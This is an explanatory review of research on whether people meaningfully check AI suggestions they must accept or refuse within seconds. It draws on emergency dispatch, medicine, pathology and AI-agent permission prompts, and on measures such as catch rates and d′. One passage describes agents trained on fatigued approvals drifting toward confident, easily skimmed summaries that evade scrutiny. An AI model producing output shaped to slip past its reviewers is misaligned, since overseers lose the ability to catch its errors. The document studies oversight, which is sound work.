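# Whether people actually check AI suggestions they must act on within seconds

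## What it means to check a suggestion in seconds

Many automated systems suggest an action and leave a person to accept or refuse it. Emergency dispatchers, hospital doctors, traders and live interpreters sometimes work this way, as do programmers who use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer and occasionally stop to ask for approval). They often have only seconds to decide, and the organisations that run these systems count on them to catch the machine's errors. People have doubted this arrangement since at least 1983, when Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out the irony that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working.

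From September 2018 to the end of 2019, software at Copenhagen's emergency call centre analysed calls as they happened and recalculated, every second, the probability that the patient was in cardiac arrest. Once the probability passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen. The dispatcher, a nurse or paramedic already talking to the caller, could ignore the alert or act on it by immediately sending an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in which the alert was shown in about half of the suspected calls and suppressed in the rest. Among confirmed arrests, dispatchers who got the alert recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%), on average about 20 seconds after it appeared. Dispatchers who got no alert recognised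 304 of 336 (90.5%), a difference small enough to be chance. In the other 22 calls with an alert, the alert was correct but the dispatcher never recognised the arrest. Dispatchers had reason to doubt the alerts, since 2,122 of the 2,581 in their group were false.

To check such an alert, a dispatcher has to notice it, compare it with evidence that does not come from the software (here, what the caller is describing), and be able to reject it while that still makes a difference. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) ask more specifically whether the relevant information is available, whether the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly, whether the overseer has the authority and skill to step in, and whether stepping in is still feasible. The check fails if the answer to any of these is no.

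Independent evidence is probably the hardest of these to get. A dispatcher can hear the caller, but someone who approves a risk score may have little besides the score. Bainbridge thought that an operator cannot verify in real time that a computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) quotes her on this; it was published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions. Even a person with good evidence can lose its benefit by looking at the machine's answer first. Ghanem writes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) that when people read the machine's verdict before forming a view, their misses are no longer statistically independent of its errors.

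The person also has to be willing to reject the suggestion. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) includes "fitting intentions" among the conditions for effective oversight. An employer can easily undermine those intentions. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

### Three kinds of deadline

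In Copenhagen, the deadline came from the emergency itself, because a patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait for a second opinion. Interpreters and traders face similar limits. An interpreter who stops to consider a suggested term misses the next sentence, and a trader who stops to consider a price may find that it has moved. Managers cannot extend these deadlines, but designers can change what people have to do within them.

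A doctor clicking through medication alerts has to answer quickly because other patients are waiting, not because any one prescription needs an answer in three seconds. Workload also sets the deadline for content moderators on social media. Automated systems flag images and videos, and moderators, often employed by subcontractors, must assess each item within seconds, as the EDPS describes. More staff or fewer alerts would give doctors and moderators more time.

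Permission prompts from AI agents usually have no deadline. The agent waits, and the person could spend ten minutes reading the command it proposes to run. People who answer in two seconds do so out of habit, because many similar prompts have turned out to be harmless. Their click looks just like the dispatcher's or the doctor's, but extra time would not help a programmer who already has plenty and doesn't use it, as it would a doctor who is short of time.

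### Vetting, relaying and automation bias

Here, *vetting* a suggestion means judging it on its merits, so that over many suggestions the person rejects wrong ones more often than right ones. *Relaying* means passing a suggestion on, or dismissing it, without regard to whether it is right. It is rarely possible to tell from a single decision which of these happened, because accepting a correct suggestion has the same result whether the person vetted it or relayed it. According to the EDPS, when an operator accepts output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated.

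The usual explanation for relaying is *automation bias*, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias produces two kinds of mistake: acting on a wrong suggestion (a *commission error*) and missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (an *omission error*).

*Automation*, a 1990s report to NASA by Skitka, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, steering continuously with a joystick while they watched gauges and a map. When a gauge entered its red zone, they had ten seconds to press a button. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. They knew that the aid sometimes failed and that the gauges never did. Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, these students missed 2.44 on average,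 compared with 0.18 for the students who had no aid and so had been watching for themselves. On six other occasions the aid's recommendation contradicted the instruments, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Yet they underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that a wrong approval counts as automation bias only if the person had contrary evidence within reach. A pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction, for example, shows the bias only if visible instrument readings contradict it. The paper applies this test to reports that Israeli analysts spent only a few seconds on each target listed by a military system called Lavender. If the analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, the paper argues, the resulting deaths should be attributed to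 wrongful use of the system by those who deployed it, not to automation bias. Calling an error "bias" attributes it to the reviewer, when the cause is sometimes too little time to check.

People also err by rejecting suggestions too readily. Jovchevski and colleagues note that researchers have long known of "disuse", in which operators neglect a machine that is more reliable than they believe, and "algorithm aversion", in which people avoid a machine's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Dismissing a suggestion by reflex is no more a check than accepting one by reflex. A Citigroup trader who clicked past warnings without reading them before sending a mistaken order in 2022 had not checked them, and would not have checked them even if the order had been correct. In Copenhagen, a dispatcher who ignored every alert would have been right 82% of the time, but would have got no help from the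 software in any real cardiac arrest.

### Why an approval rate proves nothing

A reviewer's approval rate doesn't show whether they are paying attention, although managers often use it for that. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 suggestions, 20 of them wrong, and two reviewers each approve 97%. Reviewer A refuses 30 at random, which catches 3% of the errors on average and usually lets 19 or 20 through. Reviewer B reads the suggestions and refuses 13 wrong ones and 17 right ones, which catches 65% of the errors and lets seven through.

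*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, since a reviewer can correct things that were right. Judging how well a person checks therefore takes two numbers. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong suggestions that the person refuses or corrects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of right suggestions that the person refuses. B's false rejection rate is 17 out of 980, or 1.7%. For A, both rates are 3%.

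Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, combines the two rates into one measure of skill. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, brought the theory to the oversight of AI. Imagine that every suggestion gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, stronger or weaker. Wrong suggestions give a stronger impression on average, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer draws a line somewhere and refuses whatever falls above it. *Discrimination*, written d′ and read "d prime", is the distance between the averages of the two groups:

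d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation up, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. For B, z(65%) is 0.39 and z(1.7%) is −2.11, so d′, the difference, is 2.5. For A the two terms are equal and d′ is 0, as it is for anyone whose refusals don't depend on whether the suggestion is right.

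The formula fails for rates of 0% and 100%, because z is infinite there. A reviewer who catches all 20 errors would get an infinite score on little evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends a standard correction, which adds one half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, and does the same for the false rejections. This barely changes the result for B.

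The reviewer's threshold for refusing a suggestion is separate from how far apart the groups lie. Reviewer C, for example, could be exactly as perceptive as B but more willing to refuse.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Reviewer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions refused, of 20 | 0.6 on average | 13 | 18 |
| Right suggestions refused, of 980 | 29.4 on average | 17 | 104 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 88% |
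| Catch rate | 3% | 65% | 90% |
| False rejection rate | 3% | 1.7% | 10.6% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

C catches five more errors than B but makes 87 more needless refusals. Whether that is better overall depends on the job. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a rule for when a reviewer should refuse. It sets a threshold by multiplying the ratio of right to wrong suggestions (here 980 to 20, or 49) by how bad a needless refusal is relative to a missed error. The reviewer should refuse only when the signs of trouble are at least that many times likelier under a wrong suggestion than under a right one. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 49. C's threshold is about right if a missed error is 49 times as bad as a needless refusal, and B's if it is between five and six times as bad. A low refusal rate may therefore be sensible where errors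 are rare and minor.

In the Copenhagen data, the software found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did because it had a lower threshold for raising the alarm. Across all the calls it processed, it flagged 85.0% of arrests, while dispatchers recognised 77.5%. But it also raised the alarm in 2.6% of calls without an arrest, against 0.4% for dispatchers. With arrests as the thing to detect, the formula gives a d′ of about 3.0 for the software and about 3.4 for the dispatchers, so by this measure the software was no better at telling an arrest from something else. The comparison is rough, because some of those dispatchers had seen alerts.

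A high catch rate can mislead in the same way. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people received AI advice on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfakes. When the AI disagreed with people's own judgement, they rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong and 66% of the time if it was right. They were mostly sticking to their first answer, and the two averages correspond to a d′ of only about 0.4.

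In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of words contained a given theme, some with an AI recommendation and some without. Accuracy and d′ (a measure of how well people could tell whether the theme was present) were about the same either way, but people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before saying the theme was there. A comparison of accuracy alone would have missed this shift. Knowing more about the task improved discrimination but did not protect against the shift. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, typically taking half a minute or more on each, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a control room.

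### What a full test needs

An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists and that the reviewer has been trained. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, point out that relying on such a checklist risks assuming that the oversight works. The alternative is to watch people check suggestions that include known errors, and to compare the results with those of a person working alone and the machine working alone.

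The first requirement is a set of known errors, because in ordinary work nobody has a list of the approvals that were wrong. Sometimes later records provide one, as the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry did for Copenhagen. Otherwise the tester has to plant *seeded errors* among the real cases. Planting also lets the tester include enough errors for a more precise estimate, since 13 catches out of 20 are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the machine's own. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own errors by the miss rate on errors that someone planted independently. A reviewer who misses 60% of the former and 30% of the latter scores 2, which means the planted errors show only half of that reviewer's miss rate on the machine's own.

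Comparing people who receive suggestions with people working alone, on the same cases and with the same time limit, shows how the suggestions affect attention. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) gave 120 medical students patient scenarios that each contained one dangerous prescription. Students missed the danger in 49% of scenarios with no alerts, 8% with correct alerts, and 78% with alerts that failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead. The incorrect alerts don't account for the whole 78%, because students missed the danger about half the time without any alerts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a stricter method from earlier work, which records each person's unaided answer first and counts only the correct answers that wrong advice then overturns.

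Testers seem to forget the comparison with the machine working alone most easily, and it can change the verdict. Skitka's students got 88.67 of 100 events right with the aid and 83.68 without it. The aid was right on 88, so a student who followed it without a slip would have scored 88. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's twelve failures but got about five of the events wrong that it had got right, so the net contribution of their judgement was less than one event in a hundred.

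The Copenhagen trial comes close to a full test, with a registry to check the alerts against, a group without alerts and a log of what the software would have done. Its one large gap is that the main comparison excluded false alerts, so it shows how often dispatchers failed to act on a correct alert (7%) but not how well they filtered out wrong ones. Few other studies have attempted this. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found eighteen studies published between January 2021 and August 2026, two of them randomised trials. Both trials raised concerns about bias, and together they showed no consistent improvement in dispatch.

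## Four answers to whether the person adds anything

There are few full tests, so people argue about the human check mostly from general principles and partial evidence. Some think the person does little more than pass the AI's suggestion along. Others think experienced people quickly catch bad suggestions. A third view is that it depends on working conditions, and a fourth is that the judgement should not be made in those few seconds at all. Many writers hold more than one of these views, usually because they think review fails now and have an idea of how to repair or replace it.

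### The person as a relay

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents on how people should oversee the algorithms that governments use. Green found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that people can do this. The strictest policies require "meaningful" oversight, meaning the person must be free to override the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh all the other information. Green thinks even these requirements don't make oversight work. American judges can already override the risk scores they see before deciding on bail, and they often do so to detain people who would have been released based on their scores. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong. Automation bias persists after training, and even after explicit instructions to verify the output.

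Green's complaint is that people reject AI suggestions in the wrong cases, not that they approve everything. Even a short bail hearing lasts longer than a few seconds. If people are bad at choosing which suggestions to reject there, it is hard to see why they would do better in a rush.

In medicine, *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying on doctors' watchfulness to keep AI safe. One problem is that watchfulness fades when there is little to catch, which AHRQ, the US agency for research on health-care quality, calls "vigilance decrement". A doctor who reads 20 outputs a day from a tool that errs once in 1,000 will see an error about once every 50 working days. Improving the tool may therefore make doctors worse at catching its errors.

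Doctors may also go along with a suggestion they don't believe. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could mean unnecessary treatment. But to override it, the doctor has to document the reasons, reassure the patient and risk liability for a late cancer diagnosis if the tool is right. The doctor therefore has a strong incentive to accept the flag despite disagreeing with it.

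*Who's really in the loop?*, a paper in *The Lancet*, describes another kind of error, which mainly harms people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. A reviewer who looks at one patient at a time can't see that pattern, however attentive they are.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A programmer who spends the day approving an agent's steps gets less practice at programming, loses track of the code and grows tired of the prompts, which makes them less able to step in when something unusual happens. The agent may get worse too, because developers commonly train models on human feedback. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, and people will check those even less.

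Mitchell and colleagues address the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in the middle of a long plan. That seems right, but their evidence of lasting damage is weaker, since some of it comes from developers' own accounts and from a study of brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model.

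Running several agents at once adds to the reviewer's load. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that this can begin long before any particular failure gets through.

### Experts who catch errors quickly

One reason to think the person adds something is that experts often judge well in seconds. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein interviewed fire commanders and found that they seldom compared options. They recognised a situation as one of a familiar type, and noticed when something in it didn't fit. One lieutenant pulled his crew out of a house because the living room was hotter and quieter than he expected from a small kitchen fire. The floor then collapsed into a fire in the basement. An experienced dispatcher or trader might notice in much the same way that an AI suggestion doesn't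 fit the situation.

Klein later worked out the limits of this idea with Daniel Kahneman, who was far more sceptical of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed that a hunch is trustworthy only if the situation has reliable cues and the person has had long practice with good feedback. A trader soon learns whether an order went through at a bad price, but someone who approves risk scores may never find out which approvals were mistakes.

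In *AI sees data. Clinicians see people*, Ackerson (2026), a consultant who used to be a physician assistant, remembers several brain patients in intensive care whose scans and scores showed no change but who didn't seem right. Ackerson acted on instinct each time and believes that deferring to the data would have changed the outcome. Stories like this can't establish how good the instinct is, because people seldom write about the hunches that turned out to be wrong, and those count towards the false rejection rate.

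There is better evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Green, a critic of human oversight, acknowledges a 2020 evaluation by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which found that staff were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. But these staff could compare the score with the report itself, and they had more than a few seconds to decide.

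Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that errors researchers blame on automation bias may be the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who gets a false test result from a colleague will probably also make a mistake, and nobody would blame that on too much trust in machines. To show that the machine made the difference, an experiment would need a second group that gets the same wrong information from a person or a textbook. The objection is weaker against Skitka's flight experiment, where students had reliable gauges that contradicted the aid. Even where the objection holds, it changes only the explanation of the error, since the patient still gets the wrong drug.

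Experience seems to change how people use advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors used an AI's explanation to check their own thinking, while laypeople were more likely to adopt it as their own. But even doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view, and people with only seconds to respond often have no time to form one first.

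### It depends on the conditions

A third group of writers holds that how well people check depends mostly on their workplace. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the requirements that Sterz and colleagues set out, which include self-control, something fatigue can take away. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* presents a similar list by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which also includes time to assess the output and authority to challenge it. If these writers are right, an average catch rate isn't very informative, because the same nurse might check well on a shift with ten alerts and badly on one with a hundred.

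The share of alarms that are true probably matters a great deal, since people have less reason to look hard at an alert when most are false, as they were in Copenhagen. The hospital matters as well as the software, because an alert that is useful in one hospital may only cause alert fatigue in another with different routines (Price 2026, *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*).

What the organisation wants from the person also matters. Gaube and colleagues distinguish taking over when the machine fails, catching its errors, and working with it so that the pair does better than either alone. Each is more demanding than the one before. A workplace might equip people to take over from a broken machine without equipping them to improve on a working one.

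How people use their time can matter as much as how much they have. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave participants 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier looking for the kinds of mistakes the AI tended to make or focusing on borderline cases.

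This view is hard to prove wrong, because whenever a check fails, its defenders can name a missing condition. If time to assess the output is strictly necessary, interpreters and emergency dispatchers who must act within seconds cannot provide meaningful oversight, whatever their training or authority. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to say how much time is enough, and for what sort of error.

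### Moving the judgement elsewhere

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, would rely less on the person in the room. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that current governance gives doctors a burden they are poorly prepared to carry. Often there is no suitable doctor. Price gave Michigan Law the example of a tool that does an ophthalmologist's work. If it needs an ophthalmologist to double-check its answers, it loses its value in places that don't have one.

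The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises what Price would do instead. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, would adopt tests of how a tool performs with minimal oversight by doctors. Once the tool was on the market, experts would audit random samples of its output. Where doctors stay involved, hospitals would give them a clear, limited job, such as explaining results to patients.

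Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, place the change in the doctor's role between levels A2 and A3 of their five-level scale. A2 software prepares an order that a clinician must authorise for the particular patient, while A3 software acts without that authorisation, within limits people have set beforehand. Hospitals would record the permitted actions and operating conditions, and would suspend or downgrade the software when those conditions were no longer met. Liu and Liu don't treat more autonomy as the goal, and think some tasks may properly stay at A2 or below.

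For AI agents, Mitchell and colleagues suggest similar limits on what an agent may do without approval. They also suggest automatic checks of anything that needs no judgement, so that people can save their attention for decisions that do. Green would require judgement even earlier, before the algorithm is used. A government agency would first have to justify the algorithm in writing, show evidence that any human check works, and win public approval. Green argues that the agency should improve or stop using an algorithm so poor that people must keep overriding it.

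The most radical version comes from Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They expect AI alone to provide better care than doctors who use AI, because doctors who try to correct a superior machine will probably make its results worse. (One of the four authors, Vinod Khosla, is a venture capitalist who invests in AI.) Reviewer B from the previous section shows how this could happen. B caught 13 of a machine's 20 errors but also refused 17 correct suggestions. If every needless refusal leads to a wrong decision, B's review raises the number of errors from 20 to 24. So a skilled reviewer can do more harm than good when the machine is rarely wrong, unless the machine's errors are much worse than the reviewer's.

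In *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, Wachter (2026), one of the doctors who warned about vigilance in 2024, accepts much of this, agreeing that AI will often beat doctors when it has a curated set of facts and that doctors may sometimes get in the way. The disagreement is over what else doctors contribute, since a hotel that replaces its doorman with an automatic door may discover only afterwards what else the doorman did. Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that doormen don't kill people by mistake. They also cite a study of 461 real visits in which doctors made worse treatment recommendations than an AI, despite having access to the AI's recommendations. The doctors may not have read those recommendations, though, so the study doesn't quite show that they rejected good advice.

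John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, insists in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that doctors "have to be in the loop" because health care is delivered to people. That may be a good reason to keep a doctor involved, but it doesn't show that the doctor catches errors.

### Where they part

If lack of time stops people from checking, the same people should tell right suggestions from wrong ones better when they have longer. Price and Toro-Tobon's group both attribute the problem to doctors being overstretched, and AHRQ links automation bias to time pressure and heavy workloads. But Green's judges have more than seconds, and the programmers Mitchell and colleagues describe can often take as long as they like. Klein's commanders needed very little time. Perhaps an expert can recognise a familiar error at once but needs minutes for an unfamiliar one. If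 so, a short deadline would do the most damage where the machine fails in new ways.

Everyone accepts that people often reject AI suggestions, but there is disagreement about whether the suggestions they reject are mostly incorrect. Green expects people to be bad at picking out the incorrect suggestions, while defenders of expertise expect them to be good at it, at least where they have had good feedback.

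Green is pessimistic about redesigns that rely on explanations or training. Mitchell and colleagues agree that explanations aren't enough, but have more hope for making people record their own view before seeing the AI's. They also have more hope for breaks, job rotation and planted errors, which don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time. Some of these measures suit a programmer better than an interpreter, who has no time to record a first answer. Mitchell and colleagues also concede that people may dislike systems that make them think harder.

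The last disagreement is over what would replace the person. Price, who wants more monitoring, calls the existing arrangements for medical AI deeply inadequate. In a study of 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA, fewer than a third had published results for each sex. Tools can also get worse after approval, as sepsis predictors did in 2020 when the pandemic changed who was in hospital. Limits set beforehand can't cover everything a flexible agent might do, because nobody can list it all, so Mitchell and colleagues still want a person watching while it runs. An audit can catch what the limits missed, but only after the harm is done, such as an ambulance failing to arrive or an agent deleting files.

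## How a short deadline changes the use of AI advice

The most direct test of whether a lack of time stops people from checking AI advice is to give them the same task and the same advice with and without a deadline. Few researchers have done this, and their results conflict. A model that psychologists use for quick choices helps explain the conflict, because a deadline and advice change a decision in different ways.

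### A model of a hurried choice

In an *evidence accumulation model*, a person gathers evidence bit by bit, some of it misleading, and answers once there is enough. The process is like moving a marker along a line with "refuse" at the left end and "accept" at the right. Each bit of evidence pushes the marker one way or the other, and the person gives whichever answer it reaches first. Advice to accept can put the marker closer to "accept" before the person has looked at any evidence. A deadline shortens the line because someone who must answer soon has to settle for less evidence.

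An illustration with invented numbers shows how the two combine. Suppose the suggestion is wrong, and the evidence pushes the marker towards "refuse" with an average strength of 1, while random noise, also of strength 1, jostles it both ways. Call the length of the line a, and the marker's starting distance from "refuse" z. The chance that the person accepts the wrong suggestion is

P(accept) = (e^(2z) − 1) / (e^(2a) − 1)

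If the advice starts the marker 60% of the way to "accept", then on a line of length 2 (z = 1.2) the person accepts the wrong suggestion about 19% of the time. On a line of length 0.8 (z = 0.48), the person accepts it about 41% of the time, and the average decision takes less than a fifth as long.

Most of that rise comes from the hurry rather than the advice. If the marker starts in the middle, the person still accepts 12% of wrong suggestions on the long line and 31% on the short one. The head start from the advice adds 7 percentage points on the long line and 10 on the short one.

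Hurry also makes the person refuse more right suggestions, because a little misleading evidence is now enough to reach "refuse".

| Illustration, with a 60% start | Long line (a = 2) | Short line (a = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 19% | 41% |
| Right suggestions refused | 7% | 23% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.3 | 1.0 |

If the AI is wrong in 20 of 1,000 suggestions, this reviewer's approval rate falls from 91% to 77% under the deadline. More than twice as many errors get through, although the lower approval rate might lead a manager to conclude that the reviewer had become stricter. With almost no time to decide, the reviewer would accept 60% of all suggestions, whether right or wrong, and so would be relaying them without checking.

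Advice could also reduce the weight people give to evidence against it. For example, someone who has just read "no fracture" may give less weight to a faint line on the X-ray. Suppose the marker starts in the middle, but the advice halves the strength of the contrary evidence. The person then accepts 27% of wrong suggestions on the long line and 40% on the short one. The error rate is 15 points higher than with no advice when the person has more time, and 9 points higher when they have less.

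How much extra time improves checking may depend on how advice affects the decision. Advice could give the suggested answer a head start, or it could lead people to discount the evidence against it. Longer decisions have fewer errors in both cases. Extra time reduces the influence of a head start, but people who discount the evidence may keep doing so for as long as they look.

### What advice does to a quick decision

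Several teams have fitted models of this kind to people who receive advice, and they disagree about which version is right.

In *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021) asked 24 people to judge whether pairs of aircraft on a simulated radar screen would pass too close to each other. Each person made 2,400 judgements, half of them with advice that was right 90% of the time. They had eight seconds for each judgement but usually answered in about two. They were right 89% of the time without advice, 94% when the advice was correct and 73% when it was wrong.

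The participants rejected nearly three-quarters of the wrong advice in about two seconds, but their conditions were unusually good. All the evidence was on the screen, the program flagged every mistake, and there were no borderline cases, because the aircraft either passed within 1.5 nautical miles of each other or stayed at least 8.5 apart. Participants also lost nine times as many points for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice.

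Even so, seeing the advice made them worse at spotting its errors. If they had made their own judgement without it and then compared the two answers, they would have caught about 89% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the correct advice, a d′ of about 2.5. With the advice in view, their d′ was about 2.2. But they got about 92% of answers right overall, slightly more than either the person or the machine alone.

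In Strickland and colleagues' version of the model, evidence for each answer builds up separately, and the first answer to reach its threshold wins. Advice mainly slowed the build-up of evidence for the opposite answer. The researchers also tested a version in which advice gave its own answer a head start, and found no support for it. When the advice was wrong, people who got the right answer took about half a second longer than they did without advice. The researchers see some protection in the way advice works here, because advice that only holds back the other answer can't produce a decision by itself, so the person still has to look at the aircraft.

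That protection may weaken as aids become more reliable. In *Automated decision aids*, a later study by Strickland's group, people treated an unreliable aid as an adviser but counted a highly reliable aid's advice as evidence in itself. People who trusted the aid more did this more.

In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) describe two online experiments, each with 46 lay people, who looked at X-rays and agreed or disagreed with advice about whether a bone was broken. After an unpredictable delay, a message appeared telling them to hurry. In the first experiment, they agreed with 82% of the correct advice and 26% of the wrong advice. Van Maanen and colleagues report that people were biased towards agreeing from the start, and that this bias was much larger than any difference between AI and human advice. People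 were slightly more cautious with AI, taking about a tenth of a second longer than when they thought the advice came from other participants.

A head start can't fully explain the tilt towards agreeing. The tilt appeared clearly only when the advice was wrong, and in the second experiment it reversed when the advice was right. People can't know whether advice is right before they look at the image, so something that happened while they were looking must have contributed. Strickland's group avoided this problem by not letting the thresholds depend on the correct answer.

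Unlike the two studies above, *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis (Van Rossum, 2025), varied the deadline, which makes it the closest test of the worked example. Seventy-four people judged patterns that looked like QR codes, with advice from an AI or a human that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Here the advice did mainly shift the starting point, and time pressure generally strengthened the tilt towards agreeing. When people had enough time, they leaned against the AI that was right only 60% of the time. Under pressure this seemingly useful distrust shrank, but they didn't rely more on the AI that was right 80% of the time.

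The difference may lie in the tasks. A QR-like pattern gives people little to reason about, so they welcome a hint before looking, whereas two aircraft have visible speeds and distances that people can weigh against the hint. Nobody has yet compared the two mechanisms on the same task under several deadlines, so it is unclear how much a longer deadline would reduce the influence of the advice.

### The same task with and without a clock

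The clearest sign that time pressure weakens checking comes from an experiment in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024). Online participants worked on logic puzzles in which they chose a drug for an imaginary alien by applying a list of rules to its symptoms. An AI recommended the best drug 60% of the time, a workable but second-best drug 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time.

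In the main experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with two timers on the screen and some without. One timer counted down the session. The other allowed 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when the time ran out, though people could still answer. Among those who saw the AI's recommendation before answering, the timers raised the share of bad recommendations they followed from 41% to 59%. Their average time per puzzle fell from 76 seconds to 41.

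With a short deadline, the scores of people using AI fell only from 77 out of 100 to 74, while the scores of people with no AI fell from 66 to 51. The AI alone would have scored 70, so the person's contribution shrank from about seven points to four. An employer who looked only at the results would see AI working well under time pressure and might not notice that people were checking it less.

The rise of 18 percentage points probably overstates the danger, because half of the "bad" recommendations were for drugs that would have worked, and accepting a workable answer can be sensible when time is short. The 41 seconds is also far longer than an interpreter gets.

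In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. They followed 56% of bad recommendations with the timers and 51% without, a difference that could be due to chance. People who had worked with the timers kept up much the same pace after the timers were removed, which suggests that more time may not restore checking. If a hospital or call centre relaxes a deadline, its staff may carry on at the old speed, although a 20-minute session can't show how long such a habit lasts.

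People also differed considerably in how often they followed bad recommendations, and those who followed many in the first half of a session tended to do so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into heavier and lighter followers of the AI. Even under time pressure, the lighter followers did better than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the heavier followers did no better than the AI alone. An average catch rate can therefore hide the difference between people who check the AI's suggestions and people who mostly accept them.

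Professionals' use of AI advice seems to change less under a deadline. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, recruited 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images, a countdown gave them ten seconds. The estimates came from a real AI that was very accurate on about half the images and far off on many of the others.

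Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that a common DNA test requires. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert who had been right without AI became wrong after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it. In another 29 cases, right advice corrected an expert who had been wrong. By this measure, the advice overturned more right judgements than wrong ones, even though it brought estimates closer to the truth on average.

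The countdown seemed to make errors larger but not more frequent. In the overturned cases, 19 in each condition, the experts' estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. But the errors varied so widely that, with so few cases, this gap could easily be chance. The equal counts are also inconclusive, because with 280 estimates in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real rise from 7% to about 10%.

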